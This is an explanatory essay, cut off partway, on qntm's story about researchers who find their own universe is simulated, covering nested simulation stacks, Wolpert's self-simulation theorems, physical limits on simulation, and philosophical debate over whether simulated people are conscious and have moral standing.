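# Discovering that your own computer is simulated, and whether to turn off the simulation it runs

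## What would have been discovered, and why does it raise a question about the switch?

*I Don't Know, Timmy, Being God Is a Big Responsibility* is a science fiction story by Sam Hughes, who writes as qntm, on the website Things Of Interest. In it, researchers simulate a universe on a computer and discover that somebody is simulating theirs. A simulation here is a computation that works out, step by step, how a world and its people develop. The researchers can turn off the simulation they run, but that would end a world whose people may matter morally, and whoever is simulating the researchers may face the same decision about them. What they should do is a question for ethics and for decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, and the theory of computation deals with whether anyone could ever be in their position.

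Only a small inner circle knows that the quantum computing project in the story has a machine with unlimited processing power. The researchers give it the laws of physics and a Big Bang, and let it compute the history of the universe up to the present day. Nothing in the story's physics happens by chance, so the same beginning always leads to the same history. The simulated universe therefore contains an Earth with their laboratory on it, and when the researchers look into the laboratory, they see themselves looking at a screen.

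Then they add an object to the simulated laboratory, one that the simulated physics would never have produced there, and the same object appears in the room beside them.

Up to that moment the people on the screen have done everything the researchers did, so they too have just added an object to a simulation of their own. The researchers infer that somebody has done the same to them, and that their world is one in a long chain of worlds, each simulating the next. One character guesses that the worlds near the top of the chain differ slightly and that the differences disappear further down, until each world runs a copy of itself. But the differences could just as well repeat in a cycle or never settle. The researchers also conclude that they can't turn the machine off, because the people above them are, as far as they can tell, the same people having the same thoughts, and would turn off their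 own machine at the same moment.

### Levels, and which of them a switch can end

The *host* is the machine on which a simulation runs, and it may itself be part of a simulation. The *operators* are the people who run a simulation and have a switch to turn it off. A *stack* is a chain of worlds in which each world runs the next, and a world's *level* is its place in that chain. Nobody simulates level 0; level 1 runs on a machine in level 0, level 2 on a machine in level 1, and so on.

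Suppose there is a stack of four worlds, numbered 0 to 3. Level 0 has a laboratory, made of whatever matter is like in that world, with a computer in it. That computer's memory holds level 1, a universe with a planet, a laboratory and a computer of its own. This second computer is a pattern of data when seen from level 0, but to the people at level 1 it is a box that hums and gets warm. It holds level 2, where another computer in another laboratory holds level 3. The stack ends there because the people at level 3 have not built a simulation.

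| Who turns off their machine | Worlds that end | Worlds that go on |
|---|---|---|
| Operators at level 0 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0 |
| Operators at level 1 | 2 and 3 | 0 and 1 |
| Operators at level 2 | 3 | 0, 1 and 2 |
| People at level 3 | none, as they run no simulation | all four |

Turning off a host ends every level below it but not the level that contains the host, because each world depends only on the machines above it. If the operators at level 1 turn off their host, level 0's computer keeps simulating level 1, including the room where they are looking at a dark screen. If the operators at level 0 turn off theirs, level 1 ends as well. The researchers in the story would therefore not end their own existence by using their own switch. Any danger to them would come from someone at a higher level turning off a computer that their world depends on.

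Operators could also run many simulations side by side, and the people in each could run more. The stack then becomes a tree, but the same rule holds. Switching off a simulation also ends every simulation running inside it, without affecting those on other branches.

"Turning off" a simulation can mean pausing, stopping or deleting it. *Pausing* means halting it with the intention of resuming. *Stopping* means halting it for good but keeping the saved state, from which someone could restart it. *Deleting* means destroying the saved state as well. The people inside can't notice a pause, however long it lasts, because no time passes for them while the simulation is halted. For the same reason, they can't tell during a halt whether their operators have paused or stopped them.

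The story's object test gives different results at different levels. Suppose each simulation has caught up with its host's present, and the operators at levels 0, 1 and 2 all add an object to the world below at the same moment. Objects then appear at levels 1, 2 and 3, but not at level 0. People who see one appear have strong evidence that they are not at the top, but they can't tell whether they are at level 1 or level 2, since the same thing happened at both. Operators who add an object and see nothing appear learn less, because they may be at level 0 or somebody above them may be running a different experiment.

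A letter would carry more information. The operators at level 0, having seen nothing appear, could put one in the simulated laboratory telling its occupants that they are at level 1. Level 1 could then tell level 2 its number, and so on down, provided that everyone told the truth. But each letter would be different, so its readers would become slightly different from the people at other levels. That would weaken the researchers' reason to fear their own switch, because they fear it only if they assume that the people above are just like them.

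### Two different discoveries

People can also come to suspect that they live in a simulation without running one. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) restates an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first published in 2003. The argument rests on an estimate that a technologically mature civilisation, which he calls "posthuman", could run vast numbers of simulations of its own evolutionary history, with people in them. If some civilisations reach that stage, and enough of them run such simulations, then people inside simulations far outnumber people outside who have the same kind of experiences. If there were 999 people inside for every one outside, for example, and nothing in anyone's experience showed which group they belonged to, each person should put the chance of living in a simulation at 99.9 percent. Avoiding that result requires giving up one of the assumptions, so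 at least one of three things is true: humanity is very likely to go extinct before it becomes posthuman; posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their past; or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

This argument supports only the three-way choice, so one can accept it and still believe that we don't live in a simulation. Bostrom gives the third alternative a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number. He notes that people who accept the argument often find it obvious which alternative is true, but they pick different ones, and he thinks many, if not all, of them are overconfident.

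Operators have reached the stage at which a civilisation can run such a simulation, and they have run one, so the first two alternatives look weaker to them than to us. Bostrom points out that whatever counts against the first two supports the third. But he also notes that simulations inside simulations use up level 0's computing power, and that simulators could limit this by preventing the people they simulate from using too much, or by ending their civilisation soon after they start to. If simulators did so, then unless level 0 allows infinite computation, most civilisations might be "leaf nodes" of the tree, simulated worlds that never run genuine simulations of their own. In that case, people who do run one are either an unusual kind of simulated people or at level 0. Which consideration is stronger depends on how many worlds of each kind exist, which nobody knows.

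The researchers in the story don't have to weigh any of this, because they have seen the object. Bostrom accepts that some observations would settle the matter, such as a window opening in front of us with a message from the simulators saying that we live in a simulation, or the simulators lifting us into their own level. He is very sceptical of people who claim to have spotted glitches. Such reports would turn up in any world, since people hallucinate, misremember and lie, and simulators advanced enough to create conscious people could presumably also prevent anomalies or edit the memories of anyone who noticed one. The object in the story is better evidence than a glitch because more than one person sees it, it matches what they have just done on the screen, and they could add another to check.

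The simulators in Bostrom's remark about concealment are very different from those in the story. He has in mind a superintelligent civilisation with eons of practice, which would stay hidden if it wanted to. The people one level above the story's researchers are also researchers, equally surprised, who revealed themselves by trying the same trick. An operator who has learned only that someone is running the simulation they live in does not yet know which kind of simulator it is.

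So it matters what the operators have found out. They may learn that somebody is simulating them, or that the simulation they run is a copy of their own world, and neither discovery implies the other. A window with text in it would tell them only that somebody is simulating them. Their own machine might be running a universe that doesn't resemble theirs, and the people simulating them might be historians with no reason to think about switching anything off that day. Finding their own laboratory on the screen would show that the simulation is a copy, but the operators at level 0 would find theirs there too, though nobody is simulating them. In the story, the operators need the object to get from knowing that their simulation is a copy to knowing that they are simulated.

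If nobody is simulating the researchers, there is no switch above them to fear. Even if somebody is, the researchers have little reason to think that the people above are in the same position and will do as they do, unless the simulation they run is a copy. Even in the story, the copying can't be perfect all the way up, because someone at level 0 has added an object and seen nothing appear. From then on, the people at level 0 and the people at level 1 have had different experiences and may make different decisions.

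### What the operators do not know

Operators who have made both discoveries still don't know whether the people inside the simulation matter morally, whether turning it off is safe for the operators, or whether the switch does anything. Settling one of these questions leaves the others open. Someone certain that the simulated people matter no more than characters in a novel might still leave the machine running out of fear, and someone who feels safe might leave it running for the sake of the people inside. Either of them might also suspect that the switch does nothing.

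One uncertainty is whether the people inside have moral standing, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. The simulated researchers talk, worry and argue about their own switch, but the operators can't tell from the screen whether anyone is there to be harmed or whether the computer is only computing what such a person would say and do. Turning off a simulated Earth may end billions of lives if someone is there, and may be no worse than closing any other program if not. The operators, who are simulated themselves, can't easily dismiss the question, because anything they say about simulated people also applies to them.

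The operators also don't know whether their own survival is tied to what they choose. Their switch doesn't control the computer that simulates them. But if the people running that computer reason exactly as the operators do, then the operators' decision to turn off their simulation is a sign that they are about to be turned off too. Decision theorists disagree about whether a choice that is only a sign of some outcome, and doesn't cause it, gives anyone a reason to choose differently. The people running the operators' world might also be watching, and what they see might affect what they do. The operators' choice could then affect their own survival causally, in a way that depends on who those people are and what they want from their simulation.

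Finally, the operators at level 1 may not control the switch. Every machine below level 0 exists as data on another machine. In Bostrom's account, those who simulate a world can monitor everything that happens in it, override its laws of nature, and run it again from a save point. Operators at level 1 might press the switch and find that nothing happens. Or the screen might go dark, exactly as if the shutdown had worked, while the operators at level 0 went on running a copy of level 2 on another machine.

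## Can a computer simulate the world that contains it, and could its operators find out?

The researchers in the story have a machine with unlimited processing power, so it can simulate a world that contains the same machine. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proved that an ordinary kind of computer, given enough memory and time, can also work out a later state of the whole world around it, including itself. A computer's simulation of the world that contains it, including the computer and its operators, is called a *self-simulation*. The proof refutes the argument that a computer would have to be more powerful than it is to simulate its whole world, since it would also have to simulate everything that happens inside itself. Wolpert's proof is about logical possibility, and it leaves open whether the laws of our universe would let anyone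 build such a computer.

### Two assumptions about the world

The proof uses the standard mathematical model of a computer, the *Turing machine*. It has a tape of cells with a symbol in each, and a head that is in one of a fixed number of states. At each step the head reads a symbol, and a table of rules determines what it writes there, which state it enters and whether it moves one cell left or right. The machine halts if it reaches a special state, and its output is whatever is then on the tape. Some machines never halt on some inputs. A function is *computable* if some Turing machine halts with the right answer for every input, and Alan Turing proved that some functions are not computable. For example, no machine can determine for every program whether that program will ever halt.

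Every Turing machine can be assigned a number, and a *universal* machine can imitate any other given that machine's number and input. A laptop would be universal if its owner could add memory whenever it ran out.

Wolpert divides a world into a computer and its environment, which is everything else, including the operators. Time passes in steps and nothing happens by chance, so the state of the world at the start determines its state at every later time. If, at the start, w₀ is the state of the environment and n₀ is the contents of the computer, including its program, then g(t, w₀, n₀) is the state of the whole world after t steps.

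His first assumption is the *physical Church-Turing thesis*, which he defines as the claim that g is computable. A Turing machine could then compute the state of the world at any later time from a complete description of its initial state. His second is the *reverse physical Church-Turing thesis*, the claim that the world contains a universal computer. More exactly, for any program that halts, some initial state of the world leads to the computer running that program and producing its output. Researchers disagree about whether our universe satisfies the first assumption, and Wolpert notes that cosmology might rule out the second even if the first is true.

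Wolpert defines one world as simulating another if the first world's operators could obtain any later state of the second from any starting state. They would set up their computer, wait for it to halt, and read the answer from its memory. The answer describes a single moment, but Wolpert notes that his results also hold for a series of moments.

The *simulation lemma* states that any world with a universal computer (the second assumption) can simulate any world whose physics is computable (the first). This follows almost immediately, because some program computes the future of a world with computable physics, and a universal computer can run that program.

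### How the regress ends

If a computer simulates the world that contains it, its program has to work out the future of a world in which that same program is running. The program therefore seems to need a complete copy of itself, which would need another copy inside it, and so on without end. The simulation may also never finish, because the simulated computer is simulating a computer that is simulating another.

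Wolpert solves the first problem with the logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem. The theorem is that for every computable function Q with two inputs, there is a program e whose output on any input x is Q(x, e). A programmer can therefore write a program as if it had its own full text available.

An instruction in English can do something similar: *Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction. The instruction contains a copy of only one half of itself, along with a rule for producing the whole from that half.

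Kleene's program works in the same way. For any program t that takes two inputs, let S(t) be the program that receives x and runs t on the pair (t, x). A computer can produce S(t) from t by routine editing. Let k be the program that receives a pair (t, x), works out S(t), and computes Q(x, S(t)). Let e be S(k). Running e on x means running k on the pair (k, x), which gives Q(x, S(k)). Since S(k) is e, the output is Q(x, e), as the theorem requires.

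Self-simulation is the case where Q(w₀, n) is g(Δt, w₀, n), the state after a time Δt of a world whose computer started with program n. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program n* that reads in w₀ and outputs g(Δt, w₀, n*). If the operators load n* into their computer, it computes the state of their own world after Δt. This is Wolpert's *self-simulation lemma*. The lemma needs a slightly stronger form of the second assumption, in which the program is in the computer from the start and the data come in from the environment. One program then works for every state of the environment, though a different Δt generally needs a different program. Operators who knew the laws of their world could compute n* in advance.

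The worry about time goes away because the program only has to simulate a limited period, which ends while the simulated computer is still in the middle of its own run. Suppose that simulating any period takes three times as long as the period itself. In 72 hours, the computer simulates the first 24 hours of its world. In those 24 hours, the simulated computer simulates 8 hours, and the computer inside that simulation simulates 2 hours and 40 minutes. Ten levels down, the simulation has covered less than five seconds. Further down, the chain ends at a computer that has not yet taken its first step.

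### The picture is always late

In that example the chain ended because the simulation was slower than the world. Wolpert proves that a computer that works out the state of its own world at time Δt always finishes later than Δt.

To see why, suppose the computer had finished by then. Its memory stops changing once it halts, so at time Δt the memory still holds the result. But the result is the complete state of the world at Δt, which consists of the environment and the computer's memory. The memory would therefore have to hold both a description of the environment and a full copy of itself. This is impossible because the memory would have to be longer than itself. The argument assumes only that the environment has more than one possible state.

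Suppose the operators start a run on Monday at noon, and the computer takes three days to simulate one day. On Thursday at noon, the screen shows the world as it was on Tuesday at noon. The operators see themselves sitting in front of a computer that has not produced anything yet.

The operators could also have the computer display moments during the run. Wolpert describes a program that does this by keeping a record of everything on its tape. The record already contains the computer's own past, so the computer only has to work out the environment. In his example, the environment develops independently of the computer, so nobody there reacts to what is on the screen. If such a run starts on Monday at noon and goes at a third of the world's speed, everyone watching a screen, at any level, sees the past. On Thursday at noon, the operators see Tuesday at noon, the people on their screen see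 Monday at 8 p.m., and the people on that screen see Monday at 2:40 p.m.

The live view in the story, where the researchers watch themselves watching, is therefore impossible on a Turing machine. Something close to it may be possible, because Wolpert leaves open how short the delay could be, and a delay of a microsecond would look live to a person. The story's machine is more powerful than any his proofs cover. But the argument from length still rules out an exact live view on any machine with a finite memory, however fast, because the machine would have to hold infinitely many symbols.

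Wolpert also points out that a computer could stay blank until Δt and then copy what it observes around it, as a camera would. This would satisfy his definition of simulation even though the computer had predicted nothing. He excludes this trick by requiring that nothing outside the computer affects it after some early moment. Operators who find their own laboratory on the screen should check that nothing outside the computer is affecting it, because a delayed feed from a hidden camera would look the same.

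A noticeable delay would also spoil the symmetry of the object test. If the simulation runs two days behind, an object that the operators add on Thursday appears in the simulated laboratory on Tuesday, when the people inside still have a blank screen and haven't added anything to a simulation of their own. In the story, the researchers receive the object just as they add one themselves. The object also makes the simulated Tuesday different from the one the operators remember, so from then on the simulation is no longer a self-simulation.

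### Cutting the power before the run ends

Wolpert's definition of simulating requires the computer to finish. He remarks that the operators are free to interfere with it and can even "pull the plug early", but the self-simulation lemma doesn't cover a run that they interrupt. Its second assumption is that the computer delivers its output whatever state the environment starts in. That assumption fails if the environment contains people who will cut the power before the computer finishes, so the lemma doesn't settle whether a self-simulation is possible in their case. Wolpert sketches weaker versions that need the assumptions only for some programs, starting states or lengths of time, and these could cover operators who wait for the result before they turn anything off.

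A self-simulation can't include the moment when its operators turn it off, because the host would have to keep running after that moment to compute it. If a simulation starts on Monday at noon, runs three times slower than the world, and is turned off on Wednesday at noon, the machine has run for 48 hours but simulated only the first 16, up to Tuesday at 4 a.m. The simulated operators never cut the power, because the simulation stops before it reaches Wednesday. The same is true however little the simulation lags behind the world.

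An operator about to cut the power at noon on Wednesday might worry that exact counterparts one level up are about to do the same. If those counterparts exist and their simulation runs with a delay, their own Wednesday noon has already passed. Had they cut the power then, the operator's world would have stopped on Tuesday morning. So an operator who does cut the power either has nobody above or has people above who chose differently and are therefore not exact counterparts. Every level could shut down at the same moment, as the story's researchers fear, only if the machines ran without any delay. An operator inside a delayed copy instead risks being turned off by the people above at a time the operator has not yet reached.

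### Whether physics leaves room for identical worlds

Wolpert's computer can always get more memory. He sketches how a region of our universe might satisfy his assumptions, but that region is isolated from everything else and has infinitely many physical variables available. A finite world can't supply unlimited memory. If a world consists of 1,000 bits and 400 of them are in its computer, the world has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states but the computer's memory has only 2⁴⁰⁰, so most states of the world have no description that fits in memory.

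The computer scientist Aaronson similarly argues in *On whether we're living in a simulation* that our descendants' simulations would have to run on computers that fit inside our universe. The simulated universes would therefore presumably be smaller than ours, with fewer bits and operations needed to describe them. Likewise, anyone who simulates us presumably lives in a universe bigger than ours, and so can't be one of our descendants. In such a stack of simulations, each world is smaller than the one above it, so no two are identical.

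Wolpert appears to contradict this, but he and Aaronson are describing different worlds. An older argument holds that every level must be computationally weaker than the one above, until some level is too weak to simulate anything, and Wolpert replies that the self-simulation lemma disproves its premise. The level below can be an exact copy if the computer's memory can grow without limit and its operators are willing to wait. In a world with a fixed number of bits, the level below has to be smaller or less detailed, which rules out a stack of identical worlds. Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022), in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*, reach a similar conclusion about a computer that is smaller than the universe it simulates and obeys the same laws. Simulating that universe accurately takes more resources as it becomes more disordered. When the resources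 run out, that simulation and every one further down the chain stop, unless someone outside steps in.

The no-cloning theorem of quantum physics may be another obstacle. It forbids making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, but a self-simulating computer has to start by reading in the state of everything around it. Wolpert's proof is for classical worlds, and he leaves open whether the no-cloning theorem rules out self-simulation at the quantum level.

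In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Vazza estimated the energy needed to simulate the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and a low-resolution Earth with just enough detail to agree with observations of high-energy neutrinos. In every case, he found that the energy or power required was either incompatible with physics or astronomically large. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's critical reply, *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation* (2025), the estimates rest partly on the holographic principle, which limits how much information a region of space can hold, and Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. By these estimates, even black holes used as computers couldn't run the low-resolution Earth in real time. A self-simulation can't keep up with real time anyway, and operators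 who accepted a longer delay would need less power at any one moment, though they would still have to store just as many bits.

The reply objects that Vazza can't know what is possible under physics unlike ours, though he accepts that universes with very different physical properties could produce some version of this one. Another essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, grants that a universe like ours can't simulate a similar one, but denies that Bostrom's argument requires it to. That may rescue Bostrom's argument, but it doesn't show that a stack of identical worlds is possible. Every host in such a stack has the same physics as the world it runs, which is the case Vazza excludes.

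### Simulating less than everything

A host could save computation by leaving things out. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* describes a simulation that would create what people perceive only when they perceive it, as a video game draws only the parts of a scene the player can see. Distant galaxies could then be little more than points of light.

Neukart and colleagues report an objection by physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who doubts that a simulation could leave out detail so easily. Small-scale events affect large-scale ones, as they do in weather, so a simulation that skips the small-scale events has to approximate their effects. Climate scientists do this too, but they can check their approximations against observations of the real climate. The program would also need to recognise which parts of the simulated world are conscious, predict where they are about to look, and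 fill in the details in time without visible inconsistencies. Nobody has explained how to write such a program. Supporters of the idea still need to do so, but her objection doesn't prove that it can't be done. Simulators who could pause and go back to correct a mistake would have an easier task than climate scientists.

Shortcuts are least effective for simulating a computer. The host can leave out the far side of the moon, but if the simulated people build a computer and read its results, the host has to do that computer's calculations. If each world can use a thousandth of its computing power to simulate the world below, level 1 has a thousandth of the power of level 0, level 2 has a millionth and level 3 has a billionth. After a few levels, too little is left to simulate a person.

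So the limits on size and energy are strongest as evidence against operators finding an exact copy of their own laboratory in their simulation. They are weaker evidence against operators simulating a smaller, cruder world with people in it, or against the operators themselves being simulated by a computer in a world that is larger or has different physics. But in those cases, the people running the simulation are unlikely to be exact counterparts of the people inside it, with the same thoughts.

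### The argument from undecidability

A broader objection would rule out all of these possibilities. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that no computer of any size could simulate our universe. They treat the final theory of physics as a set of axioms with rules for deriving results from them. Kurt Gödel proved that any such system leaves some true statements unprovable if it is consistent, can express arithmetic and has axioms that a computer could list. Faizal and colleagues take some of these unprovable truths to be physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. Physics would then need a non-algorithmic source of truth beyond its axioms. A simulation only follows an algorithm, so it would leave those facts out, and they conclude that our universe can't be a simulation.

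*Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025), a short comment written as a personal project, replies that this argument confuses proving things about a process with carrying it out. Its example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step by a few fixed rules. The game can imitate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can determine for every pattern whether it will ever settle down. Yet any laptop can run the game, because working out the next step doesn't require knowing whether the pattern will settle down. A commenter in the forum thread *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025) pointed out that the argument, if it worked, would prove that nobody can simulate the Game of Life.

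The reply shows that the existence of unprovable truths does not imply that simulation is impossible. Faizal and colleagues also cite undecidable problems in physics, such as whether a system of many particles will settle into thermal equilibrium. But these are general questions about every system of some kind, like the question about patterns in the Game of Life. As Redden argues, to rule out simulation by a Turing machine, someone would have to show that a physical process solves an uncomputable problem in getting from one moment to the next, and nobody has found one that does.

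If someone found an uncomputable physical process, Wolpert's first assumption would be false of our universe and his lemmas would not apply to it. Aaronson doubts that anyone will, because he thinks research on quantum gravity suggests that physics is computable. He adds that even uncomputable physics wouldn't settle whether we are simulated, because a larger universe whose physics is also uncomputable might be able to simulate ours.

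### What the operators could find out

If someone is running a self-simulation, Wolpert claims that no experiment could tell people whether they are the ones outside the computer or the ones inside. This follows from his definitions, under which the two worlds have the same laws and the same starting state. Every experiment therefore gives the same result in both, and the people draw the same conclusions. The simulation runs more slowly, but everyone in it slows down equally, and so do their clocks. The people inside also couldn't tell whether their simulators had encrypted the simulation.

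Wolpert goes further and calls it meaningless to ask which of the two is really us, but that doesn't follow from the absence of a test. Aaronson reports that when the philosopher David Chalmers heard a similar suggestion on a panel with him, Chalmers replied that if we were running a simulation, the people in it would clearly be simulated from our position, even if they could never find out. Aaronson would call the question only "pre-meaningful" unless it had consequences for what we should do or expect to see. It does have consequences for operators who can turn the computer off, because only the people inside it will cease to exist if someone does.

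The operators have no general algorithm for deciding from the laws of their world whether it can simulate itself. Wolpert derives this from *Rice's theorem*, which concerns properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The laws of a computable universe amount to a program, so the same limit applies to deciding whether a universe can simulate itself. Nor can any algorithm decide for every universe whether it can simulate another universe that simulates it in return, or whether it can simulate itself up to some moment but no further. Wolpert concludes that we can never be sure that our universe isn't one of this last kind, with a simulated version of us that will one day begin to differ from the version outside.

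That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every universe, but the operators need an answer only for their own, and a particular case may be provable. The self-simulation lemma is such a proof for any universe known to satisfy its assumptions. Wolpert also assumes an infinite environment when he applies Rice's theorem, whereas the lemma assumes a finite one. Even if the operators proved that their universe *can* simulate itself, they still wouldn't know whether anyone is running such a simulation.

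Some physicists have looked for traces of the host instead. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2014), in *Constraints on the universe as a numerical simulation*, explored what people could observe if their universe ran on a grid of points in space and time, as present-day simulations of nuclear physics do. For example, a grid has preferred directions, so a world on a grid might behave slightly differently in different directions. According to Hossenfelder, searches for signs that nature proceeds step by step like a computer program have found nothing. This is evidence against one kind of host, but others might not use a grid, or might use one too fine to detect. Even a positive result would be of little use to operators who suspect a self-simulation, because if the simulation is exact, any grid they find in their world also exists at level 0.

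A visible intervention, such as the object in the story, would give the operators much stronger evidence, because it breaks the symmetry that makes every other test fail. Aaronson, like Bostrom, accepts that a dramatic enough sign would be evidence, and gives the example of the Windows error screen spread across the sky. An event that the laws of a world can't produce shows that something outside those laws has acted on it, and operators who know their laws well enough to simulate them are well placed to recognise such an event.

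The delay would allow an even better test. If the simulation has only reached Tuesday at noon when it is Thursday at noon for the operators, they already know what happened in their own world on Wednesday. They could put a letter in the simulated laboratory that gives the time and strength of a Wednesday earthquake. The letter is unlikely to affect an earthquake a day later, so the prediction would probably come true, and no prankster inside the simulation could have made it. Its readers would learn that someone is simulating them and that the simulators' world had the same history as theirs, at least until then.

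## Do the people in the simulation have moral standing?

Suppose an operator watches a simulated man burn his hand on a stove. She can follow the signal from his fingers to his brain until he pulls his hand away and swears, but she can't tell from this whether it hurts. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether such a man could be *conscious*, meaning that it feels like something to be him, and about how far his moral standing depends on being conscious.

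### What gives someone standing

In *Reality+*, Chalmers (2022) argues that consciousness is what gives a being moral standing. He imagines an intelligence agency that creates simulated humans with complete simulated brains and tortures them to study their reactions. He thinks the natural response is that this is horrific if the simulated people suffer and perhaps acceptable if they feel nothing.

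Chalmers tests whether moral standing depends on consciousness by imagining *zombies*, which in philosophy are near-duplicates of human beings with no inner experience. A runaway trolley is about to kill one conscious human, and the driver can steer it onto a track where it will kill five zombies instead. When Chalmers polled people, most chose to kill the zombies, which suggests that consciousness matters, though other things may matter too. Given a choice between saving one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies, some people save the planet, presumably because they think intelligent behaviour gives the zombies some standing. Chalmers says his own intuition wavers here, but he favours the stronger view that a being with no capacity for consciousness has no standing, because nothing can be good or bad for it from its own perspective.

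The philosophers Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer set a stricter condition, the capacity to suffer or enjoy things. Chalmers replies with the "philosophical Vulcan", named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. A Vulcan perceives, thinks, does science and helps others, but never feels pleasure, pain or any emotion. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. Someone could object that the killing is wrong because it frustrates the Vulcan's desire to go on living. Chalmers answers that it would be just as monstrous to kill a Vulcan who didn't care whether it lived or died, though he supports this only with his intuition. If the simulation copies human beings, its operators don't need to settle this dispute, because the simulated people presumably feel pain and pleasure too if they are conscious at all.

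Chalmers believes that a perfect simulation of a human brain has the same kind of consciousness as the original, so he concludes that it would be wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. He asks anyone who finds it absurd to sacrifice a human for some computer processes to imagine that we are the simulated ones, and to consider whether our simulators could rightly kill five of us to save one of themselves. Operators who have seen the object appear in their laboratory no longer have to imagine being simulated. Chalmers uses the same test to argue against the ideas that people at the top level matter more and that people in brief simulations matter less.

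Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, start from the principle that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. They argue that some possible artificial beings, able to reason as generally as humans do and to feel joy and suffering, would not differ from humans in any relevant way and would therefore deserve similar consideration. They note that one could extend the argument to beings who live entirely in simulated worlds.

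Under Schwitzgebel and Garza's principle, an operator who thinks that the man at the stove matters less than her neighbour has to name the difference. They propose that only psychological and social differences count directly, so what someone is made of matters only if it affects how they think, feel or relate to others. The operator may have closer ties to her neighbour, and perhaps owes him more for that reason, but strangers abroad still count even though people have weaker ties to them.

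The argument shows only that some possible artificial beings have standing, and the people on the screen may not be among them. If no computation can produce consciousness, they are not conscious, and the operator can cite that as a relevant difference between them and beings that have standing.

### Whether simulating a mind produces one

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering written Chinese questions. The man's answers satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, but he is only matching symbols to symbols and understands nothing. In Searle's view, a digital computer also only manipulates symbols by rules, so simulating a brain would no more give it a mind than simulating a storm would make it wet. Searle didn't rule out conscious machines, and Schwitzgebel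 and Garza point out that he saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't understand Chinese. He objected to the idea that following a formal program would be enough, and the host in the story does nothing more than follow one.

*Functionalists* hold that a mind depends on how its parts work together, whatever they are made of. They reply that the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, and that no single nerve cell understands Chinese either. They also point out that simulating some things does produce them. The forum discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* gives the example of a simulated calculator, which really adds. The question is then whether consciousness is more like adding or more like rain, which the comparison with a storm can't settle.

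Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to specify what it would take for a simulated person to be conscious. In the weakest sense, one thing simulates another if an observer interprets its states as standing for the other's. A machine *implements* a computation if its physical states change as the computation requires for every input, not just on one run. It *realises* the computation if those states are also working parts of the machine, not groupings that an observer picked out. To *duplicate* a brain, a machine would also have to reproduce its physical make-up, and a computer doesn't do that any more than it duplicates water. But if consciousness depends on causal organisation, realising that organisation is enough, and anyone who denies that a simulated person is conscious has to say which part of the organisation is missing.

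That conclusion is conditional, and the best-known argument for its assumption is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Suppose surgeons replace a woman's nerve cells one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every signal exactly as the cells did, so her behaviour never changes. If a silicon brain had no experiences, hers would have to fade or suddenly vanish during the replacement, while she went on insisting that the colours around her were as bright as ever. In another version, someone switches control of her body back and forth between her brain and a silicon copy. If the two had different experiences, hers would change at each switch without her noticing. Chalmers finds both results very implausible and concludes that functional organisation determines experience.

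The philosopher Ned Block objects that this begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material, the woman's experience *would* change, and she might not notice. Others doubt that the chips could respond exactly as the cells did. Nitric oxide, a chemical messenger in the brain, spreads freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some nerve cells also seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, which a chip doesn't produce.

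These practical difficulties matter less for a simulated world, because its host also computes where the nitric oxide goes and how the chemicals build up. If physics is computable and the simulation is exact, the simulated woman behaves just as a living one would. Block's objection still applies, since behaving identically doesn't show that anyone is having experiences.

### Whether the hardware matters

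Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, leads to a conclusion like Searle's for a different reason. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a unified whole, which is measured by a quantity called Φ ("phi"). On this view, whether a computer is conscious depends on which of its physical components affect which others, regardless of the program it runs.

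*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), which Tononi co-wrote, argues that a computer can reproduce everything another system does without having the experiences the theory assigns to that system. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a conventional computer would probably divide into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs. An artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious, though, if its components affected one another much as those of a natural brain do. If this theory is right and the host is an ordinary computer, the man at the stove feels nothing, however exact the simulation.

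Functionalists can reply that integrated information theory makes consciousness irrelevant to what people say about consciousness. The simulated man insists that his hand hurts, and the steps that lead him to say so match those in a living man. Kanai and Ma accept the theory's claim that internal causes matter as well as behaviour. But they would count stable patterns in a computer's memory as causes, provided that changing one pattern changes the others in the right way. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the causes of a simulated person's behaviour should be sought in the circuits or in the patterns the circuits store. Observing the simulated man's behaviour couldn't settle this, because both sides predict the same behaviour.

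In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) defends the view that only living things can be conscious. He argues that a brain can't be divided into software and hardware, because a nerve cell has to keep itself alive as well as pass on signals, and the two activities are intertwined. An algorithm is only a sequence of steps. It stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between steps, whereas a living body that stopped for a million years would decay.

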